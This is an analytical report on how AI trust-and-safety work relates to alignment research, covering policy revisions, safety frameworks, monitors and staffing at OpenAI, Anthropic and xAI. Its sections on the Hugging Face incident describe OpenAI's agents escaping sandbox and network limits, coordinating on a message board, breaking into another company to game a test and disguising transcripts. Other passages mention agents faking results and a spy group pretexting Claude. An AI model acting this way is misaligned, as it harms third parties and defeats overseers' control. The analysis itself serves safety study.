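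Other changes are consistent with published cases of misuse, though Anthropic may have made them for different reasons. It no longer allows users to have Claude recommend whom the police should investigate or charge, or to build surveillance tools with it. Anthropic also clarified that certain companies are barred if their owners are based in an unsupported region, even if the companies are not. This could help it deal with foreign laboratories that distil its models.

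The revision also loosened some rules. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed its blanket ban on personalised campaign messages. A campaign may now, for instance, prepare voting information in several languages, but it still may not deceive people or misuse their data. This looks like a sensible correction, because the old ban covered useful work as well as manipulation.

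Anthropic also dropped automated publishing from its list of high-risk uses. The 2025 policy had required a qualified professional to review certain material before a customer published it automatically. The French network depended on automated publishing, but a fraudulent agency was never likely to hire a reviewer, and the old requirement mainly burdened people who followed the rules. Anthropic hasn't given its reason for the change.

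Some revisions concern how users treat the model rather than harm to people. Anthropic's new policy bans prolonged, pointless cruelty towards Claude, but only in extreme cases. According to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026), Anthropic links the ban to its research on whether AI models might have interests of their own, and Claude will mainly respond by ending the conversation. The policy still allows ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research.

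### Do safety frameworks learn from misuse?

A safety framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and specifies the stronger safeguards a model needs when it reaches one. A biology threshold, for example, might concern how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's voluntary framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

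OpenAI used tests before release to decide that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools, such a model can find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a person directing every stage. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, says the company reached this conclusion after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations. Astra wasn't yet available to the public, so OpenAI couldn't have learned this from customers' misuse of it.

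That July, OpenAI's own AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't find out until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). It then paused the training of new models for two weeks, added more monitoring of its agents and isolated its testing environments better. OpenAI says Astra played no part in the hack, but it still delayed Astra's release by some weeks. The case shows that an incident can quickly change a company's protections, but it doesn't show that misuse changes thresholds, because no customer had misused a model.

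Anthropic's list of thresholds changed between two editions of its Transparency Hub. In August 2025, the list covered autonomous AI research and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By July 2026, it covered chemical and biological weapons, automated research in key fields such as AI development, and misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. Anthropic said that a February 2026 revision reflected its current understanding of AI and of how to reduce catastrophic risks. That explanation is too general to show whether banned accounts influenced the revision.

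Neither list of thresholds includes hacking, even though Anthropic has published so many cases that you would most expect misuse to have had an effect there. Anthropic does assess hacking under a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025. The framework came out a month after the report on GTG-1002, the suspected Chinese espionage group, but Anthropic describes it as the way it complies with California's SB 53 and other regulations. The law is therefore a better explanation for the framework than the espionage case.

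None of this gives a clear example of a company changing a threshold because of misuse it observed. That may still have happened, because managers can consider misuse when they revise a framework and not say so publicly. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months on how a model might cause harm, the protections in place and the overall level of risk. The board and outside reviewers see these reports, so they are an obvious place to use what investigators have learned.

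Companies have good reason to rely on tests for the thresholds themselves. A threshold should trigger new protections before anybody gets hurt, so waiting until customers have shown that a model can help with a biological attack is too late. A lack of known cases also proves little, because people may not have tried yet or the company may not have caught them.

Observed misuse can be more useful for improving the assumptions behind the tests. Guru and colleagues found that the software around a model mattered more than the user's technical skill, which implies that testers should evaluate new models with the kind of software real attackers build. The biology cases also included trained scientists at established institutions, whereas much of Anthropic's work on weapons concerns novices. Tests of how much Claude helps novices may be a poor guide to how much it helps experts.

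Field evidence can also show whether a framework's required protections work. Opus 5 wrote a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox, which revealed a limit of the classifiers that a list of forbidden questions might not have exposed. OpenAI says its safeguards against distillation are now more like those it uses for biology and cybersecurity, but it has not said that it added a threshold for distillation.

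### How learning from misuse goes wrong

The most basic problem is that a company learns mainly from the abusers it catches. If its software is good at recognising clumsy malware requests but often misses skilled ones, staff will train the next classifier on the clumsy requests, catch more of them and may conclude that most attackers are clumsy. They can correct for some of this by reviewing random samples of unflagged traffic, as OpenAI did in 2022, and by listening to outsiders, such as the researchers who found the weaknesses in hidden reasoning without relying on a classifier to flag them.

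New safeguards can also interfere with legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake ordinary activity for hacking or unauthorised behaviour, which could slow or stop tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the flagged action, but a task sent through the API stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). That could be expensive if an agent has already worked for several hours.

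Companies may find it easier to add a restriction than to remove one, because a successful attack can make the news, while a customer frustrated by repeated refusals simply leaves. Anthropic tells users that a blocked answer doesn't in itself mean they broke the usage policy, and it offers verification programmes for security and the life sciences. These help people who can prove what they do, but students and independent researchers may find that harder. Someone who steals a verified account could also get past some of the safeguards.

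Privacy also limits what staff can learn from. Anthropic's customers, including abusers, can opt out of having their conversations used to train models, although an opt-out may not cover conversations that the software has flagged. Zero-data-retention contracts leave Anthropic with no conversations to learn from, and it said it didn't intend to train on the conversations it stored for Fable 5. Staff can still describe a known type of abuse and have a model generate examples, but they can't do this for abuse they have never seen. As a result, the company may learn much more about misuse by people with consumer accounts than about misuse inside large organisations.

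A fix may also be too specific to the case that prompted it. After OpenAI exposed the Russian operation "Stop News", the operation largely stopped generating images with OpenAI's models and asked for video scripts instead. A classifier trained to detect its images would have missed the scripts. Anthropic's new ban on planting false sources covers more than the French agency's methods, but staff still have to recognise such a campaign when it looks like ordinary marketing.

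A company could test whether an update works on more than old cases by trying it on abuse discovered in the months afterwards, including kinds that staff hadn't seen when they designed it. The company would also need to count the innocent requests the update blocked, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch all the new abuse.

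## How does this work differ from alignment research, and where do they meet?

Alignment researchers try to make models reliably do what their developers and users intend. A model can fail to do this even when every user is honest. The table compares alignment researchers' usual work with that of a trust-and-safety team.

| | Trust and safety | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A user, such as a fraudster or a spy | Possibly the model |
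| Main evidence | Incidents in live use | Experiments |
| Success | Less abuse | A method that also works on new models and new failures |
| Time scale | Minutes to months | Months to years |
| Correcting mistakes after release | Usually possible | Perhaps impossible if the model hides the fault or resists |

Banned users adapt, so investigators expect their methods to stop working eventually. A model can be misaligned without being hostile, because it learned the wrong lesson in training, for instance that looking up the answers to a test is as good as working them out. Closing an account doesn't fix that, so the developer has to retrain the model, restrict it or stop using it.

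Alignment researchers can give a model the same task 1,000 times, change one instruction and see what happens. Investigators can't rerun a crime that way, but their cases really happened, while a model may behave differently in an artificial test than in real use.

Alignment researchers have begun to collect incidents too. The Decoder reported that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers could run the models involved and analyse their training data, while abuse investigators have no equivalent when the suspect is a person.

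A safeguards team can be satisfied with a classifier that stops this year's scam, even if it has to replace the classifier next year. Alignment researchers need methods that also work on failures nobody has seen yet.

The last row of the table shows a difference of degree. If a filter misses some spam, staff can adjust it the next day, but nobody can undo a killing that a reviewer failed to prevent. Developers can still withdraw today's misaligned models, but alignment researchers worry about a future model capable enough to stop developers from withdrawing it.

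### The case for two separate problems

A model can refuse every harmful request and still be misaligned, because refusals only show how it behaves when someone asks for something harmful. It might refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent and then, on an ordinary programming task, quietly delete the tests its code can't pass.

Even an aligned model can help a criminal, because it may not know what its work is for. The suspected Chinese spies in the group GTG-1002 told Claude that it was testing a client's defences. Forged invoices can fool an honest accountant in the same way, and the accountant needs a way to check invoices rather than more honesty.

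*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that progress on one problem can make the other worse. If alignment techniques make a very capable system good at following instructions but not at resisting bad ones, it becomes useful to anyone who can instruct it, including people with terrible aims. If developers can easily correct a system's behaviour, somebody else may be able to redirect it. The paper also suggests that making a system less agentic, or less inclined to pursue goals of its own, lowers the risk of misalignment but raises the risk of misuse. This trade-off probably matters more for future systems, since less capable agents may remain open to misuse anyway.

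Much of this argument depends on whose intentions an aligned model must respect. If it only has to do what its user wants, alignment makes misuse easier. If it must also respect its developer's intentions, helping a poisoner is a failure of alignment, at least when the model had enough information to recognise the poisoner.

### The case for one problem

Trust-and-safety work and alignment research both need models that can infer the purpose of a request. Such a model is harder to misuse and should be less likely to treat "solve this problem" as permission to break into a stranger's computer. Both fields also need monitors that detect harmful actions. A monitor should flag an agent that copies another company's passwords, whether or not a person ordered the copying.

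*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats misuse and misalignment as separate risks but recommends monitoring and access controls for both. These measures keep threat actors away from dangerous capabilities. They are also a second line of defence against misalignment, meant to limit the harm if training has failed to produce an aligned model.

This is a good argument for sharing detection systems, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do after an alarm. Somebody still has to work out whether a customer gave the order or the agent acted unprompted. The company can ban a customer who gave the order, but if the agent acted unprompted, a ban would punish an innocent person and leave the fault in the model for everyone else.

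### Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team

In a 2025 post on its alignment researchers' blog, Anthropic announced a Safeguards Research Team that would work on both misuse and misalignment. The team would study resistance to jailbreaks, automated red teaming (using software to attack a model and find its weaknesses) and monitoring for both problems.

The team started with ten people, led by Mrinank Sharma. Several had already built tools against misuse. Sharma and Meg Tong had worked on the constitutional classifiers, and Ted Sumers on hierarchical summarisation.

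Anthropic said the team would work closely with the wider Safeguards organisation. This was meant to help the researchers choose urgent problems, shape the company's view of the threats, spot early signs of misalignment and learn quickly whether their methods worked in a real product. Testing in a real product is valuable to alignment researchers because a monitor that does well in the laboratory may raise far too many false alarms on live traffic.

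The announcement describes plans, so it is weak evidence of what the team later achieved. The constitutional classifiers were built to prevent misuse, and their results don't show that they would catch a misaligned model. Hierarchical summarisation is easier to adapt, because a reviewer could use the same summary to look for a dishonest user or an agent that had strayed from its task.

### When the intruder was OpenAI's own model

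The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why the distinction can be hard to apply. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Although no person had told them to, they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test.

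The table shows who noticed what. It combines OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was |
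| 27 June | An OpenAI security tool flagged suspicious scanning of the research network | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring flagged an outage | Responders took the damaged system offline and fixed the known flaws, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face's detection software flagged an intrusion | Staff contained it, told law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July |
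| 19 July | An OpenAI security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and connected their agents to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and its own investigation turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Threat-intelligence teams often use matching evidence of this kind to link fraud rings and spies to an attack.

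Hugging Face's staff wanted AI models to help them reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, but misuse safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own computers.

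Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others. On 5 July, security engineers found a hole and closed it, as they would after an ordinary break-in, but the models hadn't changed, and within three days agents had found another way to the internet. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) thought that better security controls alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

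### Who investigated, and what they could see

OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped check the findings. OpenAI later wrote that new forms of agent behaviour don't always fit its safety or security incident categories, and that responding to them can require staff from alignment, safety, security and post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. It didn't list its Intelligence and Investigations team separately, though "safety" may include it. The incident is therefore good evidence that misalignment can call for threat-intelligence methods, but not that the usual threat-intelligence staff used them.

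OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on six days of work at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

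No one has disclosed giving outsiders comparable access to the chats behind a published threat report. But OpenAI set the dates under review and could remove non-public information from the published version. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

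The investigators' evidence also had an unusual weakness, because agents had disguised small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. A ChatGPT user can lie in a conversation but can't normally edit OpenAI's record of it.

Motive was also hard to establish. OpenAI first said the agents broke in to get the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Neither explanation involves a wish to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. When that article appeared, it wasn't clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its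 complaint to law enforcement.

Public reporting followed much the same course as in a misuse case. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's notice, and published its technical report on 26 August. Because OpenAI was reporting on its own role, it had a stronger interest in the conclusions than it has when it exposes a propaganda network.

### A pause instead of a ban

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an expanded system of monitors that read the models' written reasoning and alert both security engineers and researchers. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

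A company should have strong evidence before it bans a user's account. It can pause one of its own AI agents on weaker evidence, because a mistaken pause only delays an experiment. Its monitor for agents can therefore be far more sensitive than its monitor for users.

OpenAI had such monitors before July but wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI reached this conclusion afterwards, when it knew what to look for. Staff had also received a real alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so the 30-minute rule may matter as much as the better software.

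OpenAI also found that the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the test asked the agents to attack software, and a filter against hacking might have flagged even an agent that followed its instructions perfectly. A more relevant check used another model to review each action before the agent carried it out. In preliminary experiments, this check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

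### Is a harmless chatbot an aligned one?

Ordinary users mostly see a model's good behaviour as refusals and careful answers. In a passage quoted by Stephen Casper, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano feared that companies would use alignment methods to train extremely cautious products, and that frustrated users would come to think of the whole field as "making AI systems inoffensive". He regarded alignment as distinct from these near-term uses. A model's refusal to tell a rude joke, for example, may reflect the company's taste but give very little evidence of what the model would do with access to a bank's computers.

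The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* gives a commercial reason to see such behaviour as product policy. It argues that the need for revenue will always help shape OpenAI's technical decisions, whatever the company says in public. A business might well train its chatbot to be polite because customers don't want a rude one. But training done for commercial reasons can still work, and a company can want a model to refuse bomb-making questions for the sake of both safety and its reputation.

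Casper accepted Christiano's point about a backlash but objected to the idea that work on existential safety (preventing catastrophes that could end humanity) is separate from work on current products. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* partly supports him. GPT-3 could do much of what ChatGPT later did, but only if people found clever ways to prompt it, because it had learned to continue text rather than follow instructions. Alignment techniques turned it into a product anybody could use. On this view, a helpful chatbot is evidence that the techniques work to some extent, but not that they will work on a much more capable model or in every situation.

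OpenAI's experiments after the break-in support parts of both views. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. The finished product's good behaviour therefore depended heavily on things outside the model, which fits the product-policy reading. But the result is also some evidence of alignment, because a model that ignored its developer's intentions wouldn't have improved so much when the developer stated them.

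Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough. If it applied directly to the 700 agents that took part in the attack, seven would remain, and one agent's discovery could help many others.

The message board is better evidence than a chatbot's refusals, because no user was making a forbidden request. Some agents found the board, wrote that the attack was unethical and left. Others wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, so models didn't always respect the boundaries they recognised. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then ran it after another agent posted "GO". A human criminal might have manipulated that agent just as easily. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which could help against both criminals and other agents.

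A more direct test would remove the product's usual instructions, give the model a legitimate task that it can't complete, and count how often it stops and says so. Impossible tasks seem to have contributed to the break-in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken, so the test will need kinds of broken task that weren't used in training. Otherwise it will measure only whether the models recognise the kinds they were trained on.

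## Do the two compete for staff, computing power and authority?

At OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the clearest conflicts over resources have been between product development and safety work, whether trust-and-safety or alignment research. The two kinds of safety work could also easily compete with each other, because an engineer who spends the week on a spam filter can't spend it on alignment research.

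### Three views of the rivalry

One view is that enforcement crowds out alignment research. A scam has victims and a mass shooting leads to lawsuits, while a flaw in a future model hasn't hurt anybody yet. A manager with one spare engineer may therefore choose the problem already in the news. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, came fairly close to this view when he resigned in 2024. He complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he didn't blame enforcement. Enforcement can also hurt business, and Anthropic has warned investors that removing rule-breakers could slow its growth.

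Anthropic took the opposite view when it set up its Safeguards Research Team, led by Mrinank Sharma, to work closely with the people who protect the product. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued similarly in their reply to Leike, calling for a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing.

Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, and the linguist Emily Bender worry about the reverse, arguing that talk of hypothetical catastrophes draws attention away from the harm AI already does. A company where this happened would probably staff its catastrophic-risk team well and neglect the team that handles everyday abuse.

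### What happened to OpenAI's 20% promise?

In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that share. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions.

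OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%, according to one of these people. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's capacity later grew tenfold, 20% of the old amount would be 2% of the new one.

This makes later figures hard to interpret. Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker report that the team got around 1% to 2% of computing power, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of a much larger total, the shortfall was smaller than it looks. But Kahn's sources compared the team's computing power with the July 2023 amount and still said it was nowhere near 20%.

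Internal politics also contributed to the team's problems with computing power. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted to fire Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never went back to work. Five of the sources said the problems then got worse because the team had lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the problems had existed from the start.

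Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. After he left, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and folded its work into its wider research (Goldman, 2024).

Altman and Brockman's reply is the best evidence that nearer-term safety work competed with research on making later models safe. They wanted much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about the safety of later ones. But testing a model before release is different from trust-and-safety work such as banning scammers, and none of the people Kahn spoke to said the chips went to trust and safety.

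Researchers outside safety later had similar trouble. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* reports that OpenAI's leaders rejected requests for more staff and computing power from Jerry Tworek, a senior researcher who wanted models to keep learning from new data. Dataconomy reported that the teams behind OpenAI's image and video generators also had limited resources, and traced the change in priorities to a "code red" memo from Altman in December 2025. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that OpenAI remained committed to long-term research and that combining it with real products improved the science.

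People who worked on the welfare of current users weren't obviously better off. Andrea Vallone, who left OpenAI for Anthropic, had led OpenAI's research on model policy, which overlaps with trust and safety. Two people familiar with her departure said the company had given her the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. If enforcement had been taking resources from alignment, you would expect someone in her position to have had more support.

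### Two years of reorganisation at OpenAI

OpenAI has since moved or broken up several other teams with "safety" or "alignment" in their description.

| Date | Team | Its work | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Control of future AI | OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned about 25 people |
| Early 2026 | Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned seven people |
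| July 2026 | Safety teams | Alignment, safeguards and risk tests | They now report to a vice-president of research and safety |
| July 2026 | Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Senior staff in existing teams took over separate subjects, but OpenAI denies disbanding it |

The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, despite the team's name, is weak evidence of how much technical alignment research the company does. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* explains that the team promoted OpenAI's stated aim of making AI benefit everyone.

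In the July merger, Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who already ran alignment. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, described this as the second such merger in under two years. Johannes Heidecke, the departing head of safety systems, had been responsible for both model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities, so the company was already managing some long-term and near-term work together. Chen's stated reason for the change was the pace of releases rather than the volume of abuse. According to a memo seen by WIRED, Chen told staff that the demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often.

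The dispute over Preparedness is partly about what counts as disbanding a team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut the team down and given biology, hacking and other subjects to different senior staff. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes the company's reply that it has strong leaders for each subject, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) found that the two accounts agree on this arrangement and that nobody appears to have lost a job. The concern is that no single team now looks at all the risks together.

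Several senior people left around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, the former Mission Alignment leader Joshua Achiam, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. OpenAI may have lost experience and influence through these departures, but they don't show how it spent its money, and executives from sales and operations were leaving too.

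### Anthropic's safeguards researcher and its 150 engineers

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic on 9 February 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. His team worked on both misuse and misalignment, so he would have been well placed to describe a conflict between them, but his public letter didn't mention one. He wrote about several connected global crises and about how hard it is to let values govern what people do in a fast-moving organisation. Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Research Lead Resigns With Public Warning* reports that he planned to write and study poetry.

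The Indian news site South First pointed out that the letter contains no concrete allegation. Sharma may have thought commercial pressure was weakening Anthropic's safety work, or he may mainly have wanted a different life, so his departure is poor evidence for any of the three views.

Anthropic's transfer of staff two months later is more informative. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says the work began in early April. The security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company's new Mythos model was valuable enough that well-resourced attackers would want to steal it, and employees were using far more autonomous agents.

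Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also switched from pretraining or reinforcement learning, the main stages of building a model, to safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

The resources therefore came largely from product development and making models more capable. Most of the resources went to security, such as protecting the model from theft and limiting who can see customer data, which is a different job from banning abusive users. Anthropic wrote that the effort took priority, where necessary, over other work, "including research". Some alignment projects may have lost time as a result, but the company doesn't say so.

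Another reason alignment staff were short of time that spring was that Anthropic was producing training environments, the practice tasks a model learns from, faster than it could check them. Software flagged environments where a model could earn rewards by cheating, but a person had to decide each case, and problems arose faster than staff could fix them. In April Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use.

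This resembles the backlog a trust-and-safety team has when its software flags more accounts than people can review, except that the extra work came from faster model training rather than from fraudsters. Anthropic later found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, so hiring more reviewers would have helped only if they also judged the flags well.

### xAI before the Grok scandal

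xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows what can happen when both kinds of safety work are weak. In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X discovered that they could ask its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real people so that they appeared in underwear or bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Musk said he wasn't aware of any naked images of minors.

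Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, for The Washington Post, that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. The xAI team worked to prevent major harms, such as someone using Grok to build cyberweapons. With so few people on that work, xAI's neglect of indecent images can't be explained by its having assigned all its safety staff to catastrophic risks.

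X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities. The teams also had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI. Image matching was little help because the edited pictures were new. Gold also wrote in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* that X had reportedly laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety.

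Three senior people announced that they were leaving xAI shortly before the scandal. Vincent Stark ran product safety, Norman Mu led work on safety in the later stages of training, and Alex Chen worked on the model's personality and behaviour. Their jobs covered parts of both alignment and trust-and-safety work.

Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk was promoting a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta until 2023, told them that AI companies were trying to prove that their user numbers were growing and that people would pay. Harris's explanation, which concerns present harms, is much like the one Leike gave about future harms.

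The scandal is also evidence against the idea that visible harm always gives a company an urgent commercial reason to act. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than over the same dates in December. Publicity about the images may have caused some of that growth, but so could a new model. On 14 January xAI announced that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The Post found that American users could still make such pictures in the separate Grok app. By then several governments were investigating, and xAI began recruiting more safety staff.

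Much of this account comes from anonymous former employees, who may have reasons to be harsh. The Decoder reported that one told The Verge there was "zero safety whatsoever", which can't be literally true if the company had even a two-person team. Another former engineer, Devin Kim, has sued xAI, alleging that it fired him in September 2025 before he could present safety concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). The reports of the small team and the three departures don't depend on his allegation.

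### Who can delay a release?

More staff might not have prevented the Grok scandal if none of them could stop the launch. According to Gold, X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted publicly, and Musk had told xAI employees he was unhappy with restrictions on its image generator.

OpenAI has a more formal process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how a model moves from research to use by employees and then to customers, with a safety review required before each move. A Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but the word "may" leaves open which decisions go to those bodies. OpenAI has used its power to delay, most visibly when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

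The reporting lines give research leaders a lot of influence over safety. The people responsible for risks from hacking, biology and AI self-improvement report to Jain, who reports to Glaese. It is less clear whether Chen's July change also covered the Intelligence and Investigations team, which finds and bans abusers. That team's everyday authority is over accounts, and it can act on them in minutes without asking anyone to postpone a product.

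Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* gives the arguments for and against such mergers. Safety staff who work beside the model's developers can catch a problem before it becomes hard to fix. But if they report to people whose job is to make the model more capable, they may find it harder to insist on a delay. A company could get much of the benefit of both early detection and independence by keeping safety researchers inside development teams and having someone outside those teams do the final review.

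In the spring, Anthropic's security team had unusual authority and directed an effort that stopped most new features. Trust-and-safety staff normally can't do that much, but Safeguards staff can affect a launch by finding a problem in testing, as they did with Claude's computer-use tool.

Outsiders have also gained access, though not the power to stop a release. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations examine its models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their first assignments concern models' behaviour, training and monitoring, not whether OpenAI bans the right users. That gives some support to the view that misalignment gets more attention than everyday abuse. But after the Hugging Face break-in, misalignment is also a present harm. California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging that its culture put growth and fast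 development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on that claim.

### Why a total for "safety" can't settle it

Published staffing figures are scattered and cover different things. Superalignment had about 25 people, and Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team started with ten. In July 2026, OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026) recorded that Anthropic was hiring 32 specialists to prevent uses such as weapons development, hacking and fraud, but these were vacancies rather than existing staff. No full breakdown of staff or spending by function appears to be public for OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

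Trust-and-safety and alignment teams probably draw on few of the same people. A fraud investigator from a social network couldn't easily take over an experiment on a model's internal reasoning, and most alignment researchers have never traced a scam. The teams are most likely to compete for machine-learning engineers who can build monitors and classifiers, and some of what those engineers build is useful to both.

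Computing power is easier to move between uses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that guardrails slow down a model's answers, require more computation and sometimes block innocent requests. Every prompt a classifier checks uses capacity that a researcher might have wanted. Better engineering can reduce the amount used. Anthropic's 2026 system of probes and classifiers needs less than a twentieth of the computation of its 2025-style design.

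In August 2026 OpenAI said its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The number happens to match the Superalignment promise, but that promise was for experiments on how to control future models, while monitoring checks what models do. OpenAI could therefore use a fifth of its computing power for monitoring and none for those experiments.

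A total for safety spending would have the same problem. Suppose a company doubles its safety budget from $500 million to $1 billion and spends all the extra money on checking users' prompts. Alignment research still gets $100 million, but its share falls from 20% to 10%. Enforcement crowded out the research only if the researchers asked for more money and were refused.

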